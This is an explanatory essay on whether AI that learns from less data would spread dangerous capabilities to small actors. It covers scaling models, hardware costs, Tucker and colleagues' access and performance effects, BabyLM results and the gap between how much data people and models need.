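# Would AI that learns from far less data spread frontier capabilities to small actors and raise the risk of misuse?

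## What does it mean for an AI system to learn from less data?

Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how well a machine-learning system performs for a given amount of training data. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are much less data-efficient than people, since developers train them on trillions of words, far more than anyone encounters in a lifetime. Many researchers are trying to make models more data-efficient. Some people argue that if they succeed, the few companies at the frontier (those able to train the most capable models of the day) would lose part of their advantage, and a criminal group or a lone individual could build systems that only those companies can build now. But the same companies could apply the better methods to their own much larger stores of data and chips, and someone who wants to cause harm may not need to train a model,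 since finished ones are already available to download or rent. Which of these effects matters more depends partly on what "learning from less data" means, and people use the phrase for several different things.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It processes text as tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. A model's size is the number of parameters it has.

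Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. Developers gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and unwanted material, and run the rest through the model. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of these corrections, the model can handle grammar, facts, writing styles and programming languages, because all of these help in predicting text. Pretraining needs a great deal of compute, the amount of calculation, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), individual arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised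 chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs).

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. This takes much less compute than pretraining but more human labour, because people have to write and check the examples. Developers can save some of that labour through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger or larger one.

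In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from human judges or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Dwarkesh Patel, in the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, describes this process as a way of manufacturing data. The developer uses compute to generate hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, a checker picks out the good ones, and the model trains on those. This only works if the model sometimes succeeds, so developers also pay specialists to write worked solutions and marking schemes, hundreds of them or more for each skill, according to Patel. A developer therefore needs both engineers to run the training and experts whose work the model can imitate.

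Running a trained model is called inference. Each answer takes a little compute, and more if the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it replies. Some developers keep their parameters private and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so users benefit from the pretraining without paying for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that earlier improvements came mostly from larger models and more pretraining, while recent ones have come increasingly from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and extra compute during inference.

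### Three kinds of saving

Suppose a software company publishes a new programming language with a manual and a few thousand sample programs, and almost nothing else about the language exists. What would it take for an AI system to write good programs in it?

A developer who trains a model from scratch has to teach it nearly everything: English, arithmetic, what a loop is, and then the new language. Greater data efficiency in pretraining would reduce the text needed for all of this, perhaps from twenty trillion tokens to two trillion. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tests how good a model could become with only 200 million tokens of text, tiny by commercial standards, but no limit on compute. The researchers ran the same text through the model repeatedly, used regularisation (a restraint on the parameters that discourages mere memorising), made the models larger, and combined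 the predictions of several separately trained models. Extrapolating to unlimited compute, they estimated that the combination would match the standard recipe with 5.17 times less data. They could then distil the group into a single model an eighth of the size and keep 83% of the benefit of combining models. They project that the saving would persist with larger bodies of text, though this is a forecast from small runs. The saving also came from using more compute, which is one reason to consider the need for data separately from the need for chips.

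Adapting an existing model takes far less work. A model that can write Python and Java already has the general ideas of programming and lacks only the details of the new language. A developer could fine-tune it on the few thousand sample programs. With even less effort, a user could paste the manual and a dozen programs into the prompt, the text sent to the model with a request. This changes none of the model's parameters, so the model can use the new language only while the material stays in the prompt.

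Adapting a pretrained model sometimes takes very few examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they had generated with state-of-the-art models. The methods in *Pre-training under infinite compute* also improved data efficiency more in adaptation than in training from scratch, with a 17.5-fold gain over ordinary continued training on mathematical text. Patel takes the opposite view. He writes that an educated person does not need a hundred different professors to learn a new programming language, whereas AI models do, even after pretraining. He offers no measurement for this. The two positions may be compatible, since a thousand examples might be enough to draw out an ability the model gained in pretraining but far too few to teach it a new one.

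A developer can also keep the quantity of data the same and choose it better. A careless selection of a thousand programs might contain nine hundred near-copies of the same exercise, while a careful one would cover every feature of the language, correct the mistakes, and explain each program. In active learning, a long-established technique, the developer identifies the examples the model would learn most from and collects those next. Better selection can raise performance per example without any change to the learning method, but it creates more work for whoever chooses the data. Patel thinks that most recent progress has been of this sort. In his view, developers have widened and improved their data enormously, and it is unclear whether their models have become much better at learning from any given example. If he is right, evidence that models "need less data" than they used to may instead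 be evidence of expensive work on the data.

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, express these differences in a simple mathematical model. They write *f*(*d*) for the performance a system reaches with an amount of data *d*. They assume that more data always improves performance, but by less and less beyond some point, and they ignore the cost of computing. Greater data efficiency then means that a system with *d* performs as if it had more data. In one version, the improvement is equivalent to adding a fixed amount of data *c*, so performance becomes *f*(*d* + *c*). This suits transfer learning, in which a system carries over what it learned from other data, such as how to write Python. In another version, the improvement multiplies the value of the developer's data, so performance becomes *f*(*a* × *d*), with *a* greater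 than 1. Tucker and colleagues connect this version with better-chosen data.

Who benefits depends largely on which of the two versions applies. Suppose a small group has 1,000 sample programs and a large company has a million. A fixed bonus worth another million programs gives the group the equivalent of 1,001,000 and the company 2,000,000, so the gap shrinks from a thousand to one to about two to one. A tenfold multiplier gives them the equivalent of 10,000 and ten million, so the gap stays at a thousand to one. Open-weight models resemble the fixed bonus because everyone who downloads one gets the same large head start. A better training method is more like the multiplier, at least if everyone learns of it.

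### What small actors and large developers can spend

A small actor is an individual, a criminal group or a small organisation without a frontier developer's money, chips, data or staff. Small actors vary widely in the resources they do have.

An individual might own one good graphics card. Nvidia's most powerful consumer model, the GeForce RTX 5090, came out in January 2025 at a suggested price of $1,999. By October 2026 it cost $9,400 in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026), which takes the figure from the monthly survey in TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). That survey uses the cheapest card in stock in each country. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) gives a lower price of about $6,900, from a different tracker, and attributes the rise to data centres' demand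 for memory chips. A card of this kind can run and fine-tune smaller open-weight models, but it can't pretrain anything close to the frontier.

The same individual can pay by the token instead of buying or renting hardware. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, charges $0.15 for a million tokens of new input to its V4.1 Flash model and $0.60 for a million tokens of output outside peak hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim*. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words.

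A group with some funding can rent data-centre chips. In mid-October 2026, an hour on one Nvidia H100, a widely used older chip, cost $2.74 on an index of actual transactions and $3.53 at the median advertised rate, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those rates, a hundred H100s for thirty days would cost between $197,000 and $254,000. Newer chips cost more, and EconoTimes put the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. Running a model is much cheaper than a training project on that scale. The call-centre consultancy in the Tom's Hardware report paid $18.37 an hour, or about $13,200 a month, to rent four H200s and run V4.1 Flash itself. It concluded that it could buy the same work for less from DeepSeek directly. Small actors also can't count on hardware becoming steadily cheaper, since rental rates rose by 20–70% over the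 past year, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*.

Frontier developers spend far more. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, paid $8.95 billion for computing between January and June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it paid in the same months of 2025, according to the company's share prospectus as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Renting the hundred H100s for the same six months at the lower rate would have cost about $1.2 million, or one five-thousandth of that $5.93 billion. Anthropic's spending does not all go into one model, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a single leading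 system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is still over a thousand times the group's monthly bill.

### Misuse, and who would gain

Misuse is when someone deliberately uses or develops an AI system to cause harm. A person who asks a coding model for software to break into a hospital's network, and then breaks in, is misusing it. So is a developer who trains a model for that purpose. If a well-meaning programmer installs faulty code from the same model and the hospital's network fails, the damage may be just as bad, but it is an accident. A system that escapes its operators' control is a different problem. This definition matches the category of malicious use in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers crimes such as fraud, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The report treats malfunctions and wider effects such as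 lost jobs separately. Data efficiency could also affect accidents. According to Tucker and colleagues, a system trained on less data may have been trained on fewer unusual cases and so fail more often when conditions change, but this concerns reliability and has little to do with who can obtain a dangerous capability.

Better data efficiency can help an actor in two ways. The actor can reach a given level of performance with less data, which Tucker and colleagues call the access effect, or reach a higher level with the same data, which they call the performance effect. The size of the improvement also matters, as does whether it comes in pretraining or adaptation. A tenfold gain in pretraining would cut a requirement of twenty trillion tokens to two trillion, still a huge collection, while a thousandfold gain would cut it to twenty billion, which a small group could plausibly assemble. A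 tenfold gain in adaptation might cut a thousand examples to a hundred. That would save a few days of work in ordinary programming, but it could matter much more in a field where only a hundred good examples exist, or where the people who hold them keep them secret. If data efficiency rose tenfold or a thousandfold, which actors would gain capabilities that they could not already get by other means, and which capabilities would those be?

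## Why might better learning from little data put dangerous capabilities in more hands?

If a criminal group can't build a dangerous AI system because it has too little training data, a method that needs less data could remove the obstacle. Tucker and colleagues gave this argument its first full treatment in 2020. They began by asking whether greater data efficiency would expose the big AI companies, with their huge stores of data, to competition from firms that have little. They concluded that the intuition that it would was only partly right, and they were just as cautious about misuse.

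Many researchers want AI to become more accessible in this way. In *More learning, less data*, Albert Gu lists "democratization" among the benefits of data efficiency, because few organisations can afford to collect and prepare enormous datasets. The argument about misuse is that a method that lets a small hospital build a system it could not build before might do the same for a fraud ring.

### How one improvement has two effects

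In Tucker and colleagues' model, performance *f*(*d*) always rises with the amount of data *d*, but returns eventually diminish. Beyond some amount *m*, the more data a system already has, the less it improves from an extra batch of size Δ. Formally, *f*(*d′* + Δ) − *f*(*d′*) < *f*(*d* + Δ) − *f*(*d*) when *d′* > *d* > *m*. For example, a model learns more from its first thousand sample programs than from another thousand after it has seen a million.

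Better data efficiency replaces *f*(*d*) with *f*(*g*(*d*)), where *g*(*d*) is the amount of data an actor would have needed before the improvement to do as well as it now does with *d*. The fixed bonus, *f*(*d* + *c*), and the multiplier, *f*(*a* × *d*), are both special cases. The function *g* only has to rise smoothly with *d* and always be greater than *d*.

The performance effect follows because an actor with data *d* now has the equivalent of *g*(*d*), which is more than *d*, and more data always improves the actor's system. The access effect follows because *g*(*d*) is greater than *d* and *g* has no sudden jumps, so some smaller amount *d′* is now worth at least *d*. An actor with only *d′* can therefore match the performance that used to require *d*. With a tenfold multiplier, *d′* is a tenth of *d*. With a fixed bonus of *c*, *d′* is *d* − *c*, and any performance that used to require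 *c* or less now requires no data of the actor's own.

Every improvement therefore produces both effects, as long as everyone can use it. How large the effects are and who benefits most depend on the shapes of *f* and *g*.

### Three actors and one threshold

Tucker and colleagues cite several experiments in which performance followed a power law, meaning it was proportional to the amount of data raised to a fixed power. For example, if a system's error is 8.95 × *d*^−0.15, where *d* is the amount of data, then a hundred times more data roughly halves the error. The exponent here is chosen for easy arithmetic, not measured.

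Suppose a small group has one billion tokens of training data, a mid-sized company has 100 billion and a large developer has ten trillion. The last figure is modest by current standards, since *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Suppose also that a model becomes useful for some harmful task, such as finding flaws in other people's software, once its error falls below 15%. That takes about 690 billion tokens, so at first only the large developer can build such a model.

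| | Error at first | Data multiplied by 10 | One trillion tokens added | Data raised to the power 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group (10^9 tokens) | 40.0% | 28.3% | 14.2% | 29.3% |
| Mid-sized company (10^11 tokens) | 20.0% | 14.2% | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Large developer (10^13 tokens) | 10.0% | 7.1% | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Small group's error divided by the large developer's | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 4.6 |

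With a tenfold multiplier, the mid-sized company crosses the threshold, because its 100 billion tokens are now as useful as a trillion were before. The small group would need a multiplier of about 690 to cross it. All three errors fall by the same 29%, so the small group's error is still four times the large developer's. Under a power law, that ratio stays the same for any multiplier, because *a* appears in both errors and cancels when one is divided by the other.

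If everyone instead gets the same bonus of a trillion tokens, all three actors reach the harmful capability. The bonus gives the small group about a thousand times as much data as before and cuts its error by almost two-thirds, but it gives the large developer only a tenth more data and barely changes its error. A smaller bonus might not let anyone new reach the capability. With 500 billion extra tokens, the small group and the mid-sized company would both improve a lot, to errors between 15% and 16%, but would still fall just short.

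The last column of the table represents a method that works better the more data it has. It makes the small group's billion tokens worth about eight billion, and the large developer's ten trillion worth about 200 trillion. The large developer pulls further ahead of the small group, yet the mid-sized company still crosses the threshold. A harmful capability can therefore spread while the leader's advantage grows, because a model only has to be capable enough to cause the harm, even if better models exist.

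The result also depends on the threshold at which the harmful capability appears. If the threshold were an error of 30%, the mid-sized company would have the capability from the start, and the tenfold multiplier would give it to the small group as well. If it were 8%, nobody would have the capability at first, and the multiplier would give it only to the large developer. An improvement in method can therefore spread existing dangerous capabilities to smaller actors and also create new ones at the frontier.

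The example leaves out the cost of computing, as Tucker and colleagues do in their model. This omission is serious because one of the main studies they cite found a power law only when researchers made the AI model larger as they added data. In another experiment, more data improved performance only marginally when the AI model stayed the same size. The small group might have the equivalent of a trillion tokens and still lack the chips to train an AI model large enough to benefit from them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) later adapted Tucker and colleagues' model to spending on compute.

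### What follows for misuse and for large companies

Tucker and colleagues argue that the risk of misuse grows as more actors gain a capability, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them is malicious. Suppose that one actor in 10,000 would use a capability to cause serious harm, and that each decides independently. The chance that at least one would misuse it is 0.05% if five companies have it and 63% if 10,000 actors do.

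Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, does expect numbers like these. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that researchers will eventually replace language models with a learning method closer to that of the human brain. He guesses that this method could train a human-level system from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, and that tens of thousands of actors could then probably train superhuman systems. That would be a much bigger change than a tenfold multiplier. Byrnes defends his hardware estimate in a separate essay. He is mainly worried about systems that escape human control, but if he is right about the number of actors, it would matter for misuse too.

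Tucker and colleagues observe that data efficiency already matters for some kinds of misuse. Deepfakes, for example, would be much less disruptive if each one required thousands of hours of video. But defenders benefit too. A program that finds flaws in software can help a criminal break in, or help the software's maker fix the flaws before release. Tucker and colleagues don't conclude that misuse would rise overall. In their view, the net effect depends on whether attackers or defenders have the natural advantage in a given field, how quickly people adopt protective measures, and whose tools improve faster.

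They also doubt that large companies would lose their advantage. A recommendation system that raises customers' activity by 5% earns much more for a company with a billion customers than for one with a thousand. In a market where the best product takes nearly all the sales, a method available to everyone doesn't change which product is best. And if an improvement lets only a few companies make a useful product, such as a self-driving car, the market may become more concentrated.

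Small improvements can also matter a lot when a system is already good. If a system does a task correctly with probability *p*, its average number of successes before the first failure is *p*/(1 − *p*). Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 increases that average from 99 to 999. If each error rate in the example above is the chance of failing a task, the tenfold multiplier raises the small group's average from 1.5 successes to about 2.5, and the large developer's from 9 to about 13. The large developer gains more uninterrupted work, even though the small group's error rate falls by more percentage points.

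Most of these commercial advantages don't protect anyone from misuse, because a fraudster doesn't compete with Google for customers and can profit from a model far from the best. But existing resources matter in crime too. An established fraud ring with stolen identities and ways to launder money would gain more from a better model than a beginner who has neither, so greater access might strengthen existing criminal groups more than it creates new ones.

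Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they write that a fixed bonus lowers the value of an extra unit of data and a multiplier raises it. This value affects how hard companies will work to collect more data. A multiplier makes each new token count for more, but it also moves the actor to a flatter part of the curve, where more data helps less. In the example, the second effect is larger, so an extra token reduces the error by about 29% less after the tenfold multiplier than it did before. If real models behave like this, better methods could weaken the incentive to collect data even for companies that keep their lead.

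### The argument in five premises

The argument that data efficiency would increase misuse by small actors can be written as five premises:

1. Researchers find a method that gets much more performance from the same amount of data.
2. Small actors can use the method.
3. A lack of data was what kept those actors from a dangerous capability.
4. The improvement is large enough to take them past the point where a model lets them do serious harm that they could not do before.
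5. Defences do not improve fast enough to cancel out the added danger.

**The method improves.** Nobody has yet shown that a vastly more efficient way to train language models exists, but investors are funding the search for one. According to The Decoder, the startup Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million to build systems that need far less data, and Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, has the same aim. AI systems might also speed up the search. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a possible loop in which a model generates training data, trains on it, and so gets better at generating more. The premise would be false if this work produced only small gains, or if the gains came mainly from expensive selection of data, which is how Patel explains most recent progress. In the second case, a small actor would have to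 pay for the same work or find published results.

Whether small actors get a method for learning from less data depends partly on who discovers it. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Competitors can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, but according to Patel they can't recover the developer's training tricks that way. If a frontier company finds the method and keeps it secret, its lead may grow. Byrnes, however, thinks that people who publish their papers and code are doing the decisive research, using small experimental models.

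Other researchers can also rediscover a secret method. *how powerful ais get cheap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares AI with cryptography. The American and British governments secretly developed important encryption algorithms, and a few years later academic researchers rediscovered and published them. Secrecy would have to last long enough to matter, and it would also have to cover the finished models, because a company that kept its method private but released an open-weight model would still give everyone the resulting capability.

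The same history shows that once one barrier is gone, another shortage can become the main obstacle. Researchers published the encryption algorithm RSA in the late 1970s, but consumers' computers weren't powerful enough to run it until the early 1990s, and the delay nearly bankrupted the company selling it. A small actor with an excellent learning method might likewise lack chips or skilled staff, in which case better data efficiency would change little until those became cheaper.

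Data efficiency also adds little to the danger if small actors already have the capability. People interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) said that ready-made tools had already made scams and fake nude images easier to produce with little technical skill. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes how developers can also move abilities from large models into compact ones that run on consumer devices. These risks remain even if AI never learns from less data.

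Better learning from little data would most plausibly spread dangerous capabilities where useful data is scarce and no existing model has learned from it. Tucker and colleagues give harmless examples of scarce data, such as ancient languages with few surviving texts and expensive medical or chemical tests. A dangerous field with the same shortage would give more reason for this concern than ordinary fraud, for which examples are plentiful.

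**The gain crosses a threshold.** Pilz and colleagues use "performance" for a direct measurement, such as a model's error in predicting text, and "capability" for what the model can do in the world, such as solve a programming problem. Performance usually improves gradually, but a capability may appear suddenly. A small actor could therefore improve performance a lot and still be unable to do anything new, like the small group in the example when its error fell from 40% to 28.3%. A small further improvement might then make a large difference to what it can do.

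These thresholds differ between fields, and nobody can infer them from a general measure of model quality. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they note that specialised models can need much less compute. The protein-structure model AlphaFold used about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3, a language model from the same year. The premise would be false for a given kind of harm if small actors still could not reach the threshold, or if users of a model that crossed it still lacked something else essential, such as materials or a laboratory.

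**Defence falls behind.** Cheaper computing eventually gave strong encryption to almost everyone, including criminals, but *how powerful ais get cheap* describes this as a gain for security, because encryption protects people from attack more than it helps attackers. If AI worked the same way in some field, wider access could make that field safer. A large developer could also use its better models to find and fix weaknesses before others exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

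Defenders also need time. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, following Pilz and colleagues, stresses the interval between a frontier company telling governments about a dangerous capability and malicious actors acquiring it. The speed of progress in data efficiency could determine the length of that interval. If data efficiency in the example doubled every year and everyone could use each improvement, the mid-sized company would cross the threshold in a little under three years and the small group in between nine and ten. If a single thousandfold breakthrough were published openly, both would cross it as soon as they could train new models. Software makers would then have perhaps a few months to fix flaws that they might otherwise have had years to find.

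## How far are today's systems from learning as much from as little as people do?

Children hear between ten million and a hundred million words in early development, while developers train many current language models on one to ten trillion, according to *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026). The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on small amounts of text, set their limit at a hundred million words, based on how much a child hears by age 13. They note that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, was trained on 1.4 trillion words, well over 10,000 for every word a 13-year-old has heard. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, assuming they hear and read about 2,000 words an hour.

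The ratio of a model's training data to the language a person learns from depends on the model. Twenty trillion tokens is 100,000 times a person's 200 million, and the ratio would reach a million only for a model trained on 200 trillion. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model, on about 40 trillion tokens, or 200,000 times a person's total. In 2023, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* put the gap between models and children at only 1,000 to 10,000 times. The ratio has grown since then because developers train models on more text, not because models have become worse at learning, so it partly measures how much text developers can afford to use.

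It also leaves out what the learner ends up knowing. A frontier model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law, medicine and programming, which is more than any person could learn in a lifetime. A fairer test would be to train a model on as many words as a child encounters and see what it learns.

### What a model learns from a child's share of words

BabyLM has run this test since 2023. In its two main English tracks, teams train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, and the model can go through them at most ten times. The best-known benchmark, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Individual people score about 90%.

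*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best models from several years of this research. The top scorer, GPT-BERT, learns both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones. It scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words, and only 86% after 100 million. A model can therefore learn most of the grammar in BLiMP from about as many words as a small child hears.

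Models do much worse on the constructions that linguists find most interesting. English-speaking children learn to turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into "is the dog that is barking hungry?" by moving the second "is". GPT-2, an older design, scored 65% on a set of such constructions after training on 10 million words. It hardly beat chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Children handle syntax much as adults do by about age five, when they have heard roughly 50 million words. Bazin and colleagues conclude that no model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently matches people on any grammar test. Wilcox et al. (2025), who include organisers of the competition, read its first round more favourably. They say it showed that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a way that resembles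 human learning.

Grammar is also the easiest part of language to learn from little text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries came close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, a test of grammar. On tests of language understanding, such as whether one sentence follows from another, the entries fell short of both Llama and people. The organisers also tested whether the models could do tasks from a prompt alone, without fine-tuning, and found that 100 million words were too few for this ability to develop reliably. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism behind it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The ability to pick up a new programming language from a manual in the prompt seems to come from large-scale pretraining, so a model built from scratch on little text would be harder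 to adapt as well as less knowledgeable.

Recent progress has been slow. In 2025, no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winning method, GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained under the new rules. The best entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while GPT-BERT averaged 63.0. In the 2026 round, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 59.5, the highest in that track at the time of writing, on a test of elementary world knowledge where guessing would give about 50.

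Scores on the 10-million-word track are just as close. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reproduced its leaderboard from 8 September in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. Their model led with an average of 42.25 over nine measures, and the best model from any other team averaged 41.80. On a test of everyday physical common sense, the listed models scored between 36 and 41, where guessing would score 37.5. However, most teams in the competition have modest budgets, so these results don't show what a company could achieve by spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the same problem.

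### Why people might need so much less

Patel believes the gap is real and that people learn in a fundamentally more efficient way. Samuel Knoche argues in the LessWrong essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that developers could mostly close the rest with techniques they already know.

Patel gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Knoche replies that the teenager has already spent most of two decades learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. The network in a self-driving car has to learn all of this as well as how to drive.

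Knoche supports his reply with an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who asked people to play a simple platform game and then removed visual cues players normally rely on. In some versions, plain blocks replaced the recognisable objects, or textures hid which ladders and ledges a player could use. In another, the researchers turned the whole game on its side, so that gravity pulled sideways. When they masked the main cues about objects all at once, people's finishing time rose from under two minutes to over twenty. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves. Removing most of the same cues barely affected a learning program that played a smaller, related game, because it had no prior knowledge of what objects such as ladders are for.

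The experiment shows that much of people's speed at a new task comes from what they already know, but it doesn't show that they needed a lot of data to acquire that knowledge. Patel estimates that a new driver has had 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their cars, even counting the driver's sixteen years of earlier life. Knoche attributes part of this gap to the small computers in cars, which can only run small networks, and smaller networks need more data. Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which limits it to a network more than a thousand times smaller than a brain, if one parameter counts as one synapse.

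People might also inherit some of their knowledge. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to hold the equivalent of a pretrained model. It holds about three gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. Patel and Knoche largely agree that evolution could still have supplied good rules for learning and good goals to learn from. Knoche lists inborn drives such as curiosity among the likely causes of the gap.

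They disagree most about what happens after pretraining. If a lack of prior knowledge explained the whole gap between models and people, a pretrained model should learn new skills about as quickly as an educated adult. Patel thinks it doesn't explain the whole gap, because developers hire specialists for each skill. Knoche says that a frontier model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use a new software library correctly after reading its documentation once. But a notation is much less to learn than a profession, and neither essay reports the most direct test, in which people and pretrained models would learn the same new skill from the same material.

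**Sensory experience.** Children see, hear and touch the things that words refer to, while language models learn mostly from text. Knoche estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10^15 bits of information by age 12, about 15 times as much as a dataset of 40 trillion tokens contains. Patel puts all of a person's sensory input up to adulthood at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The estimates differ by a factor of roughly a thousand, mainly because there is no agreed way to convert vision into tokens.

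Blind people are a problem for this explanation. Vision makes up nearly all of the sensory data that reaches the brain, yet people born blind are as intelligent as everyone else. Byrnes makes the same point about deafblind people. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, and that this is enough. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, another essay on the gap, is more cautious, noting that deaf and blind people can do much worse on language tasks, though their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, often remains normal. This is strong evidence against the quantity of sensory data as the explanation. It is weaker evidence against the idea that some physical experience matters, because even a deafblind child can touch things, move around and find out what happens.

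Language models don't seem to learn more from each word when trained on the way parents talk to children, in simple sentences about things in front of them, though children might. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Competitors in BabyLM have also tried presenting text in order of difficulty, without consistent gains.

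To compare homes, Feng and Frank trained 144 small models on recordings from the homes of 16 children, 100,000 words at a time. Each child's models predicted speech from that child's home better than speech from the other homes, almost entirely because of vocabulary, but no home's speech clearly produced better grammar. Children also choose what to look at and ask about, and in theory a learner who chooses well needs far fewer examples. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, this probably doesn't explain much, because the things children choose don't look especially informative.

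**Brain size.** A human brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each counts as one parameter, which is a very rough equivalence, the brain is perhaps 15 to 20 times larger than the biggest current models, whose sizes outsiders can only guess. Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, so size could explain part of the gap. Patel uses the scaling law from the Chinchilla research to work out how much. The law predicts a model's error *L* from its number of parameters *N* and its training tokens *D*:

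*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *E* is the error that no model can avoid, and the DeepMind researchers estimated the other constants from many training runs. Making the model larger shrinks only the middle term. Even an infinitely large model would have the error in the last term, which depends only on data.

Suppose a developer has divided a fixed amount of compute optimally between model size and data. The two terms then satisfy α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β. With an infinitely large model, the middle term would vanish, and the last term could grow by the same amount without raising the total error. The data could therefore shrink by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With the published values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this factor is about 8.5, close to the tenfold saving that Patel gives.

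Even with unlimited parameters, a gap of 100,000 times would thus fall only to about 12,000. The formula may not hold so far from the models the researchers tested. The saving would also be larger for the many commercial models that developers keep small and train on extra data to make them cheap to run. Even so, size alone seems to explain only a small part of the gap for any model trained in the standard way.

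The size of the remaining gap is uncertain, but probably large. Prior knowledge accounts for many of the most striking comparisons, such as the one with driving. It accounts less well for language, because a BabyLM model trained on as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered, and allowed ten passes through them, still understands much less. For the spread of capabilities, the reason for the gap matters as much as its size. If people use a better learning method that nobody has discovered yet, someone might find it suddenly, and the thousandfold improvements that would help small groups most are at least possible. If Knoche is right, progress will come through separate improvements, and most of them will save data by using more computing power, which small actors lack.

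### Learning inside a simulator

Knoche considers learning by simulation one of the pieces missing from language models. A chess player can consider a move, imagine the reply and reject the move without playing it. Similarly, in model-based reinforcement learning, a program uses its experience to learn a simulator of its surroundings, often called a world model, and then practises inside it. A little real experience can then support a lot of practice. In ordinary reinforcement learning for language models, the model improves only from attempts it actually makes.

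EfficientZero V2 (2024) shows how much less practice a game-playing program can need. Its developers tested it on 26 Atari games from the 1970s and 1980s, allowing it about two hours of play on each and starting it with no knowledge of any game. DQN, the program that made Atari a standard test in the 2010s, needed hundreds of hours. As EfficientZero V2 plays, it learns to predict how the game and the score will respond to each action. Before it moves, it samples several possible actions and simulates their consequences, spending most of its effort on the promising ones. It also uses its improved simulator to learn more from recordings of its earlier play.

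EfficientZero V2 scored an average of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's score. It beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. The average is high because the program far outscores the human on some games, though it falls far short on others.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human tester |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
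| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
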